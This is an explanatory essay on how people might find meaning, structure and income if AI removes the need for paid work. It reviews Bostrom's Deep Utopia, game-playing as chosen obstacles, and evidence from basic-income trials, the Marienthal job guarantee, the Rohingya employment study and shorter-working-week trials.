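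The wording of the question explains some of the gap between 37% and 5%. A plumber who repairs the showers at a golf club does useful work, but might hesitate to call it a contribution to the world. In 2023 the sociologist Simon Walo analysed an American survey in which 19% of respondents said they rarely or never felt they had a positive effect on their community and society. This answer was more common in the occupations Graeber had singled out. The share of jobs that feel pointless is therefore probably well below Graeber's estimate, though not trivial.

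Soffia and her colleagues also found that workers who felt useless tended to have poor wellbeing. This suggests that Graeber was right about how much pointless work hurts. People without jobs wouldn't have to pretend to be useful, but feeling useless may harm them at home too, which gives some support to those who worry about a world without jobs.

### Lives that never depended on wages

Many people have lived without a job and not despaired. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* suggests aristocrats, bohemians, monks, athletes and the retired as models for a future without jobs. Each group had something that a whole society might not be able to copy.

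Russell credited the old leisure class with nearly everything he called civilisation, including the arts and sciences, but also thought it extraordinarily wasteful. For every Charles Darwin, who lived on family money, he counted tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought beyond fox-hunting and punishing poachers. The gentlemen may have been perfectly happy, but they had servants, local authority and the pleasure of ranking above their neighbours, and that pleasure would disappear if everyone were a gentleman.

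Monks and nuns usually work, though they earn no wages. The sixth-century *Rule of Saint Benedict*, which many monasteries still follow, calls idleness "the enemy of the soul" and sets hours for manual labour, reading and prayer. Catholic teaching has kept this broad idea of work. Pope John Paul II wrote in 1981 that people become more fully human by working, and he counted study and care at home as work. On that view, work doesn't have to be paid, although deep redundancy would still be a problem.

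A larger community offers a closer parallel to basic income. The economist Eli Berman found in 2000 that ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel studied full-time in religious schools until they were about 40 on average, though their families were often poor. Government subsidies, charity and their wives' earnings supported them. These men don't seem to lack purpose, because everyone around them regards study as the best thing a man can do. But they are weak evidence for the rest of the world, because full-time students were also exempt from military service, and the community demands a great deal of its members, including obedience to rules that most people would not accept in exchange for a sense of purpose.

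Children are the largest group who live without wages. A seven-year-old who spends the summer building dens produces nothing, yet few people would call the summer wasted, though adults can regard her play as preparation for adulthood. Some philosophers and religious teachers question the search for purpose. Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a blog review of Nick Bostrom's book, points out that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and calls this a stronger reply than most of Bostrom's. It also argues that Bostrom writes about people much like himself, left-wing academics in rich Western societies, and focuses too much on their culture's current values.

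### Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom regards the loss of paid work, which he calls shallow redundancy, as the easier problem. His answer is a "leisure culture" that would teach people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport, art and food, according to *Deep Utopia*, a review by the philosopher Hammerton (2024). Schools would have to change first because they now prepare children to be useful, Cuthbertson reports from an interview with him in *AI and the meaning of life*. Some nostalgic jobs might also survive, and Bostrom gives the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians in Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025).

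Bostrom then supposes that technology goes as far as physics allows, so that human effort serves no practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". Most hobbies would then lose their practical side. People go running partly to stay fit, but tiny robots could condition their muscles while they slept. They study Spanish to speak it, but a machine could edit the language directly into their brains. Even parents might find that a robot did the job better, so that each hour they spent caring for their child would do the child slight harm.

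This stage may be very far off. Bostrom told the interviewer that installing a skill in someone's brain could require reading and altering trillions of connections without damaging their personality or memories. Until a mature superintelligence could do that, anyone who wanted to understand a subject would still have to study it. Most people now alive are therefore more likely to face shallow than deep redundancy. Bostrom thinks the extreme case is still worth studying because it shows which things people value in their own right and which they value only for their results.

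#### What would be left

Bostrom offers five "rings of defence" against the claim that life without the need to work would be worthless. People could feel enormous pleasure. They could have richer experiences, because enhanced minds would see more in a poem or a theorem than anyone can now. They could do things for their own sake, such as drinking tea or walking the dog. They could take on artificial purposes, such as climbing a mountain. They would still have ties to other people and to traditions, which give them reasons to do things that no machine could do for them.

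Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes these answers as meeting stricter and stricter standards for what counts as cheating. Someone who distrusts pure bliss may be satisfied with art, while someone who wants drama and the chance of failure needs a mountain to climb. Anyone who insists on making a difference to others is harder to satisfy, and the reviewer finds Bostrom's solution gimmicky. Bostrom suggests that one person could promise to be miserable unless another climbs Everest. The climb would then save the first person from misery, and the promise would give the climber a purpose.

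Ties to other people are a better answer. A daughter may want her own father to speak at her wedding even if a robot would give a wittier speech. Bostrom argues that continuing an existing relationship has a value that even an indistinguishable substitute could not supply. A believer can't send a machine to fast or pray in her place, and a grandson can honour his grandmother's last wish only by carrying it out himself. In these cases someone still needs a particular person, which is what Bryson fears people would lose. But the father has this purpose only as long as his daughter prefers him to an AI companion, and Amodei worries that many people could become addicted to such companions.

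#### Can a life have meaning without producing anything good?

Bostrom tests his optimism against the view of the philosopher Thaddeus Metz that a meaningful life must be oriented towards the good in a way that produces value in the world. Nobody could live that way if machines already did everything better. Bostrom replies that people could still love and appreciate what is good, and would have more opportunity to do so than now. In his own theory, meaning comes from a purpose that takes up much of a person's life and lies beyond their everyday concerns. A contemplative nun could have such a purpose without making anything.

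Hammerton objects that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory allows for meaning in utopia. Bostrom doesn't defend the theory against its rivals or explain how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning. These omissions matter to someone who wouldn't give up being of use for any amount of pleasure, but not to someone who thinks meaning is one good among several.

### Games as chosen obstacles

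The best-known defence of artificial purpose is *The Grasshopper* (1978) by the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts the rule that she must hit it with a club because without the rule there would be no golf. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines supplied everything anyone wanted. A man there who loved carpentry could have a finished house at once, so if he built one himself he would be choosing an unnecessary obstacle. He would be playing a game, and so would everyone else who did anything difficult. John Danaher, who helped develop the idea of the achievement gap, has similarly argued that people might lead meaningful lives playing games in virtual worlds once AI had cut them off from scientific and moral achievement.

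Overcoming an optional obstacle can be an achievement when the difficulty is what the activity is for. Danaher and Nyholm deny that people can earn more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. An accountant who does the books on an abacus when she has a spreadsheet deserves no extra credit. Yet they count Lee Sedol's 18 world titles as achievements, even though it made no difference to the world who won. The accountant's books serve a purpose and the abacus only delays them, while a game of Go has no purpose that an easier method would serve better. People don't think climbing Everest is pointless, even though, as Astral Codex Ten observes, a climber can pay for a helicopter.

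An activity can be meaningful even if people could have avoided it. Having a child is optional for many people, and few would call it meaningless. But someone else's life depends on how a child is raised, which isn't true of golf or most other games. A footballer who scores in a World Cup final delights millions, but not everyone can have such an audience. People do care about human contests, even when computers can easily beat the players. The Economist reports that revenues from competitive video gaming may reach nearly $11 billion by 2032, but most of that money will go to a few stars and their teams.

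Games also need suspense. Astral Codex Ten describes a world where scientists can read a weightlifter's genes, know the perfect training plan and predict to the kilogram what she will lift next year. The winner would be whoever missed fewer training sessions because of events such as a funeral. Team sports would keep more uncertainty, but genetic engineering could make it impossible to say what counts as an unfair advantage. Designers could invent new games faster than anyone solved the old ones, though players would have to agree not to look up the answers.

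Suits had his own doubts. At the end of the book the Grasshopper, his main character, has a vision of people in utopia who can't bear to learn that they are only playing. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that scientists must solve long-solved problems again. A hobby may seem worthwhile partly because the rest of life is serious. A nurse who plays football on Thursdays doesn't need the match to matter, because her work with patients does. Games could give people achievement, company and something to get better at, but they probably can't replace the feeling of being useful to someone.

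### Does it matter that a machine is better?

Amodei replies more simply that meaning never depended on being the best. In the 2024 essay quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), he calls it very likely a mistake to think a task is meaningless just because an AI could do it better. Most people are not the best in the world at anything, and this seldom bothers them. They also enjoy many activities that have no economic value. Sedol took the opposite view when he retired, saying that even if he became number one he would not be at the top. But he was one of the few people who had ever had reason to care about being the best.

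This answers the worry about status better than the worry about usefulness. An average nurse is not the best nurse in the world, but her ward would be short of staff without her. If machines could do the job, she would be unnecessary as well as outclassed. Amodei partly concedes this, acknowledging that people today contribute through comparative advantage and may find meaning in the economic value they produce. In 2026 he wrote that society needs to break the link between producing economic value and self-worth, and that it might fail. He also described a darker possibility, in which an AI watches everything people do and tells them what to do next, and they live well but without freedom or pride in anything they have done.

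The economist Tyler Cowen expects people to have too much meaning in their lives for a long time, rather than too little. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) predicts that people will have to rebuild almost every institution around AI, from think tanks to film studios. He notes that the United States took 40 years to make good use of electricity, and he expects this rebuilding to be faster, but to take much longer than a year or two. Meanwhile, he works harder than before because he gains so much from learning each new system. His description fits his audience better than it fits a laid-off call-centre worker, whom nobody is asking to help rebuild institutions. Still, it suggests that a post-work society would arrive gradually, and that some people would find purpose in building it while others were already trying to live without a job.

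### Which of these disputes could evidence settle?

Several of the disagreements are about facts. Arendt and Russell differ over whether people who are used to jobs can learn to use their freedom well, and a study of a permanent basic income that followed children into middle age would help to answer that. Researchers could also ask the same workers about their jobs every few years to study Scripter's question, whether automation creates as many chances for achievement as it removes. Estimates of the share of jobs that feel pointless range from 5% to 37%, and better-worded surveys could narrow that range.

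Countries whose governments live on oil revenue, and so depend less on their citizens' taxes, offer a partial test of Bryson's fear. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and reported no such effect in 2011. Oil states still need some of their people to work, so even if researchers settled this question, the answer would not show what happens to citizens whom the economy doesn't need at all.

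More data would not settle other disagreements. Suppose a woman lives on dividends, spends twenty years learning the cello, plays only for herself and is happy. A machine plays far better, and nobody else would be worse off if she stopped. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether her life was meaningful, if one of them thinks a meaningful life has to benefit someone else. Argument can still help, because anyone who denies meaning to her playing should also be willing to deny it to amateur musicians today, and most people are not.

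Unearned income could accommodate both views while jobs lasted, since people who wanted to be needed could go on working. Under deep redundancy, they would have no way to be needed unless someone kept the machines out. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where utopia would not operate, so that a climber who fell into a crevasse would really die. Astral Codex Ten asks whether a climber who changed her mind at the bottom should be able to call for rescue. If she could, the danger would no longer be real, and if she couldn't, someone would have to let her die to keep other people's climbs meaningful.

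## What could replace what jobs provide?

Besides pay, a job gives most people what Marie Jahoda listed, such as a timetable, company, status and a sense of purpose. It often also gives them more control over their lives. A basic income or a dividend directly replaces only the pay, so a great deal depends on how much of the rest people can find for themselves.

### What people find without a wage

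Social contact may be the easiest benefit of work to replace. In European surveys that Chan and colleagues review, unemployed people did not necessarily see less of their friends and family than workers did, and were sometimes among the most sociable. They did give up clubs and outings that cost money, mostly because they were poor. Many socialized mainly with other unemployed people, perhaps to avoid feeling judged, but that would matter less where few people had jobs.

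A secure income also seems to give people more say over their lives. *Economics for Inclusive Prosperity* reports that recipients in the German basic income trial felt freer to decide how to live, and that the researchers link this feeling to their better mental health. *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-being and Mental Health* reports that people who work short weeks often say they chose them because they want freedom and autonomy.

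Volunteering is the best-studied unpaid source of purpose, and older adults seem to get most of the benefit from the first hour or two a week. A pensioner who drives patients to hospital on Tuesday mornings may gain about as much as one who does it every day. According to Chan and colleagues, the benefits are larger for people who do several kinds of voluntary work and who feel appreciated. But most people in these studies had a career behind them, and a 35-year-old who had never had a job might need to volunteer for more hours. Volunteer drivers might also feel less appreciated if patients had self-driving cars.

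People with hobbies, especially physical ones, tend to age more healthily, and people who join clubs or cook tend to have less depression. This is weaker evidence for the benefits of hobbies than it looks, because people who become depressed often give up activities such as choir, so the depression may come first.

Caring for relatives can help or harm people, depending on how much they do. Grandparents who babysit now and then tend to have better mental health, while those who are the main carer tend to have more stress and lower wellbeing. American and Chinese studies both find more strain among grandfathers than grandmothers. A basic income that let a daughter give up her job to look after a father with dementia day and night might leave her worse off. If her three brothers also had free time and shared the care, it might benefit all four of them.

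### How much paid work is enough?

In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues looked for the smallest amount of paid work that brings the mental-health benefits of a job. They used a British survey that interviewed about 71,000 people repeatedly between 2009 and 2018, and compared each person's mental health across years on a scale from 0 to 36. When unemployed men took jobs of up to eight hours a week, their score rose by 1.11 points, compared with 1.78 points for a job of about 40 hours. For women, the figures were 0.93 and 1.16. Working up to one day a week brought about 60% of the full-time gain for men and 80% for women.

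But men who had not been looking for work, for example because of illness, showed no clear gain until they worked more than 32 hours. Women's life satisfaction hardly changed, no matter how many hours they worked. The gains were also small, at one or two points out of 36.

If one day of work a week is nearly enough, structure can't be the main thing a job provides, since the other six days are as empty as before. Part of the benefit may come from people being able to say they have a job, and that part would shrink in a society that no longer expected them to have one. Employers were willing to pay for the eight-hour-a-week jobs in the survey, so the result may not extend to jobs that a government invents.

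### Cash with and without work

The cleanest comparison of money alone with money and work comes from refugee camps in Bangladesh. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees to three groups. One group had a job for two months that took about two and a half hours a day, three days a week. They walked around their part of the camp four times a day and tallied their neighbours' activities. A second group received the same money for answering a weekly survey, and a third received only a small fee.

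The job raised an index of wellbeing by 0.21 standard deviations. The money alone raised it by 0.06, which could be chance. About two-thirds of the workers were willing to give up a cash payment to keep working for a while without pay.

The job took about seven and a half hours a week, close to the British minimum. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that companionship or a sense of serving the community explained the gain. The workers spent the rest of their day much as before. But they felt more valuable to their families, which suggests that status within the family matters more than Jahoda's theory implies.

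The refugees had fled mass killing, most were depressed, and the law barred them from ordinary jobs. They had very little else to do. Someone with a basic income in Hamburg has libraries, sports clubs and evening classes, so money alone would probably help more there than it did in the camps.

### The job guarantee in Marienthal

A job guarantee is a public promise of paid work to anyone who wants it. From October 2020 to March 2024, Lower Austria's employment service offered one to residents of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that now includes Marienthal, who had been out of work for at least nine months. One of them, Werner V., aged 60, had applied for more than 600 jobs in three years, according to UKRI's *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work*.

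In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) describe an experiment they helped design. They sorted 62 unemployed residents into pairs of similar age, education, health and work history, and randomly chose one person from each pair to start the programme four months before the other. After about eight weeks of training, participants took a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or joined a new social enterprise. Its workers restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and planned a bicycle trail. They earned the minimum wage for their occupation, around €1,500 a month, which is less than half the local average. Nobody refused a job, though they could have done so without losing their unemployment benefit.

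In February 2021 the early group had jobs and the others had only just begun training. Each score below runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column shows how often chance would produce a larger gap if the jobs had no effect.

| | Early group | Late group | Chance of a larger gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 3% |
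| Regular activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Contact with others | 0.65 | 0.57 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Structured time | 0.72 | 0.67 | 17% |
| Social status | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61% |

The jobs clearly improved people's finances and the recognition they felt, and probably kept them more active. The gains in company, purpose and structure may be real, but only 43 people answered these questions, too few to be sure. Kasy and Lehner's summary for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes large improvements in all three, which is more than this comparison can support. The jobs raised incomes by about €390 a month, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the work from that of the money.

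The two groups rated their status equally, but both rated it about 0.1 higher than long-term unemployed people in similar towns did. Perhaps the promise of a job was enough to raise their ratings. Only about a third of the people approached in the other towns replied, so that comparison is less reliable.

This job guarantee does not seem to have replaced ordinary jobs or made unemployed people stop looking for work, as critics of such schemes expect them to do. Over three and a half years, participants worked 771 days on average, compared with 216 for similar people in the other towns, and they also spent slightly more time in unsubsidised jobs. People who had been out of work for less than nine months found jobs at least as quickly as elsewhere. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026) also found no displacement in another temporary Austrian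 scheme, but no measurable short-run effect on health either. A much larger scheme might still displace ordinary jobs, because ten thousand workshops restoring furniture might put carpenters out of business even though one in a small town is unlikely to.

A 2023 briefing from INET Oxford forecast that the Marienthal scheme would have no net cost. The version of the study accepted for publication, *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), estimates that the scheme cost €237 a month per participant and raised their income by only €102. If the aim were only to raise incomes, the government could have given participants the €237 directly, so the other €135 paid for whatever else they gained from having a job.

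### Would anyone respect a made-up job?

The social theorist Jon Elster argued in 1988 that a government can't create self-respect by guaranteeing work, because the self-respect people get from work comes from making something others want. A worker who knows her job exists for her own good is, in effect, receiving a benefit payment that requires her to keep set hours.

The experiments give only a partial answer. Participants in Marienthal felt more recognised in jobs that the government had created, but those jobs met real needs, such as elderly residents' need for help with errands. If a robot could run the same errands for less, the residents might see the helper as the one being helped. Some would still prefer a neighbour, so a job guarantee would work best if it focused on work that people want a person to do. Guaranteed jobs would also probably have low status if they paid the legal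 minimum while the few remaining private jobs paid high wages.

Public jobs can have high status when governments spend enough on them. In 2001 the state employed more than 60% of working citizens in most Gulf countries, and 90% in the United Arab Emirates, while migrants did most of the private sector's work, much as machines might in a post-work economy. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones, probably because they have more security, higher pay and lighter workloads. Many young citizens stay unemployed for years rather than accept a private job. This shows that people like good jobs, whoever provides them, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would like a modest job that everyone was entitled to.

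The Civilian Conservation Corps, an American relief programme of the 1930s, is closer to a job guarantee. It sent unemployed young men to live in camps, plant trees and build parks. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Anna Aizer and others in which taking part added about a year to the men's lives and 4.6% to their lifetime earnings. A randomised trial of Job Corps, its modern successor, produced similar results. Neither programme raised wages or employment in the short run, so an evaluation after two or three years would have missed the benefits. The camps also provided regular meals and medical care, which may explain why the men lived longer and grew taller. Still, this is some of the best evidence that organised work can help people just starting out, who would be the hardest group to occupy in a society without jobs.

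### Paying people to take part

In 1996 the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a compromise between a basic income and a job guarantee. His participation income would go to everyone who contributed to society, for example by studying, training, caring for a child or a frail relative, or volunteering for a recognised organisation. People too ill to contribute would also receive it. In 2015 he suggested a standard of about 35 hours a week, which people could reach by combining activities.

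No country has adopted the full scheme, so its effects are still debated. It could give carers and volunteers the public recognition that a basic income does not. But Jurgen De Wispelaere and Lindsay Stirton objected in 2007 that officials would either have to check how millions of people spend their week or accept almost any claim, which would make the condition meaningless. Research on volunteering suggests that 35 hours is far more than people need for their own wellbeing. Compulsion might also reduce the gain in wellbeing, since people do better when they choose what they do.

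Economics for Inclusive Prosperity makes the general case against such conditions. Someone who would gain from an activity can take it up without being forced, so a condition can only take options away. This argument assumes people know what is good for them, which supporters of a participation income often dispute.

### Sharing out the remaining work

Kamerāde and colleagues would rather shorten everyone's working week than replace jobs with a basic income. Kamerāde told the University of Cambridge that if there were too few full-time jobs for everyone, paid hours should be shared out so that nobody missed the mental health benefits of a job.

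Trials of shorter working weeks have gone well, but they tested a much smaller change than giving up paid work. In Iceland, about 2,500 public employees moved from 40 hours to 35 or 36 between 2015 and 2019 without losing pay. Their wellbeing improved, and services mostly held up. In a British trial in 2022, 61 organisations with about 2,900 workers cut hours for six months on full pay. By the end, 71% of the workers reported less burnout and 39% less stress, and 56 of the organisations kept the new schedule. In 2025, the sociologists Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and their colleagues reported similar gains for nearly 2,900 workers at 141 organisations in six countries, while workers at 12 companies that kept their usual week showed little change.

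All of these employers had volunteered, and probably expected a four-day week to suit them. Workers also got the same pay for fewer hours, so their hourly wage rose. None of the trials shows how people would feel about working one day a week and living mainly on a dividend.

A shorter week does not automatically create jobs for others. The economist Jennifer Hunt found in 1999 that cuts in the standard week in West German industry had not raised employment. Hiring five people for one day a week each means training five people, and an employer who could use a machine would have even less reason to hire them. Sharing out work on the scale that Kamerāde and colleagues have in mind would probably need a law or a subsidy.

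### When should a government subsidise work?

Korinek and Juelfs propose a strict test. A job's benefits to the worker are not in themselves a reason for a subsidy, because someone who enjoys a job will already accept less pay for it. A subsidy makes sense only if the work also benefits other people in ways that its price leaves out, or if workers underestimate what it does for them. The right subsidy is:

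(benefit to others + true benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects) ÷ value of a dollar

If someone who runs a neighbourhood repair workshop gives other people $4 worth of company an hour and underestimates the gain to their own life by $3 an hour, the right subsidy is $7 an hour. If they instead overestimate that gain by $5, the right subsidy is minus $1, so the government should slightly discourage the work. Long commutes and competition for status also lower the right subsidy, because they make other people worse off. Since a dollar matters less to richer people, the same benefits would justify a larger dollar subsidy in a richer society.

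Political stability may be the largest benefit to others, if mass idleness led to unrest, but it is very hard to measure. There is more evidence on whether people underestimate the benefits of work. Most of the Rohingya workers were willing to do the job unpaid, and everyone in Marienthal who was offered a job took it. These people seem to have known what work did for them. This supports offering jobs to people who want them, but not pushing them on others.

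Korinek and Juelfs prefer an unconditional basic income to benefits that depend on working, and expect that societies will eventually find better ways than jobs to provide stability and company. Kasy and Lehner see a basic income and guaranteed jobs as complements, with the income going to everyone and the jobs mainly to the long-term unemployed. The evidence fits their view better than either policy alone, at least while most people still have jobs. Cash helped Germans who already had work and friends a lot, but did very little for refugees who had neither work nor much else to do.

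### Depending on one payer

A worker's bargaining power depends on what they could do if they quit. As long as private jobs exist, a basic income strengthens workers even if they stay in their jobs, because a waitress who could live without her wages can refuse to put up with an abusive manager. A job guarantee has a similar effect, because a private employer that offers worse conditions than the public job can't keep its staff. A benefit that goes only to people with jobs has the opposite effect, because anyone who loses the job loses the benefit too.

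If machines did most of the work, the government would be the main source of income, and nobody could leave it the way workers can leave an employer. Gulf citizens are already partly in this position. After oil prices fell in 2014, their governments tried to move them into private jobs, but many lacked the skills or expected more pay than private employers offered. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to objections by restricting protest and public debate, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite.

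The design of the payment affects how much power officials have over individuals. Under a job guarantee, someone who criticised the mayor could lose both their wage and their workmates. Under a participation income, an official decides whether running a small newspaper counts as a contribution. An unconditional payment leaves officials the least discretion, but a parliament can still cut it for everyone.

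Several sources of income would be safer than one. A person with $10,000 from a basic income, $10,000 from shares in their own name and $10,000 from a day's work a week would lose a third of their income if one of them failed. The protection would be weaker if the same few companies paid the dividends, the wages and the taxes that fund the basic income.

Votes help too, though Alaska shows their limits. In 2016 the governor cut the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund by about half because of a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. The next governor won office promising to pay the dividend in full, but it has mostly stayed below the amount set by the old formula since. Alaskans could absorb the loss because most had wages.
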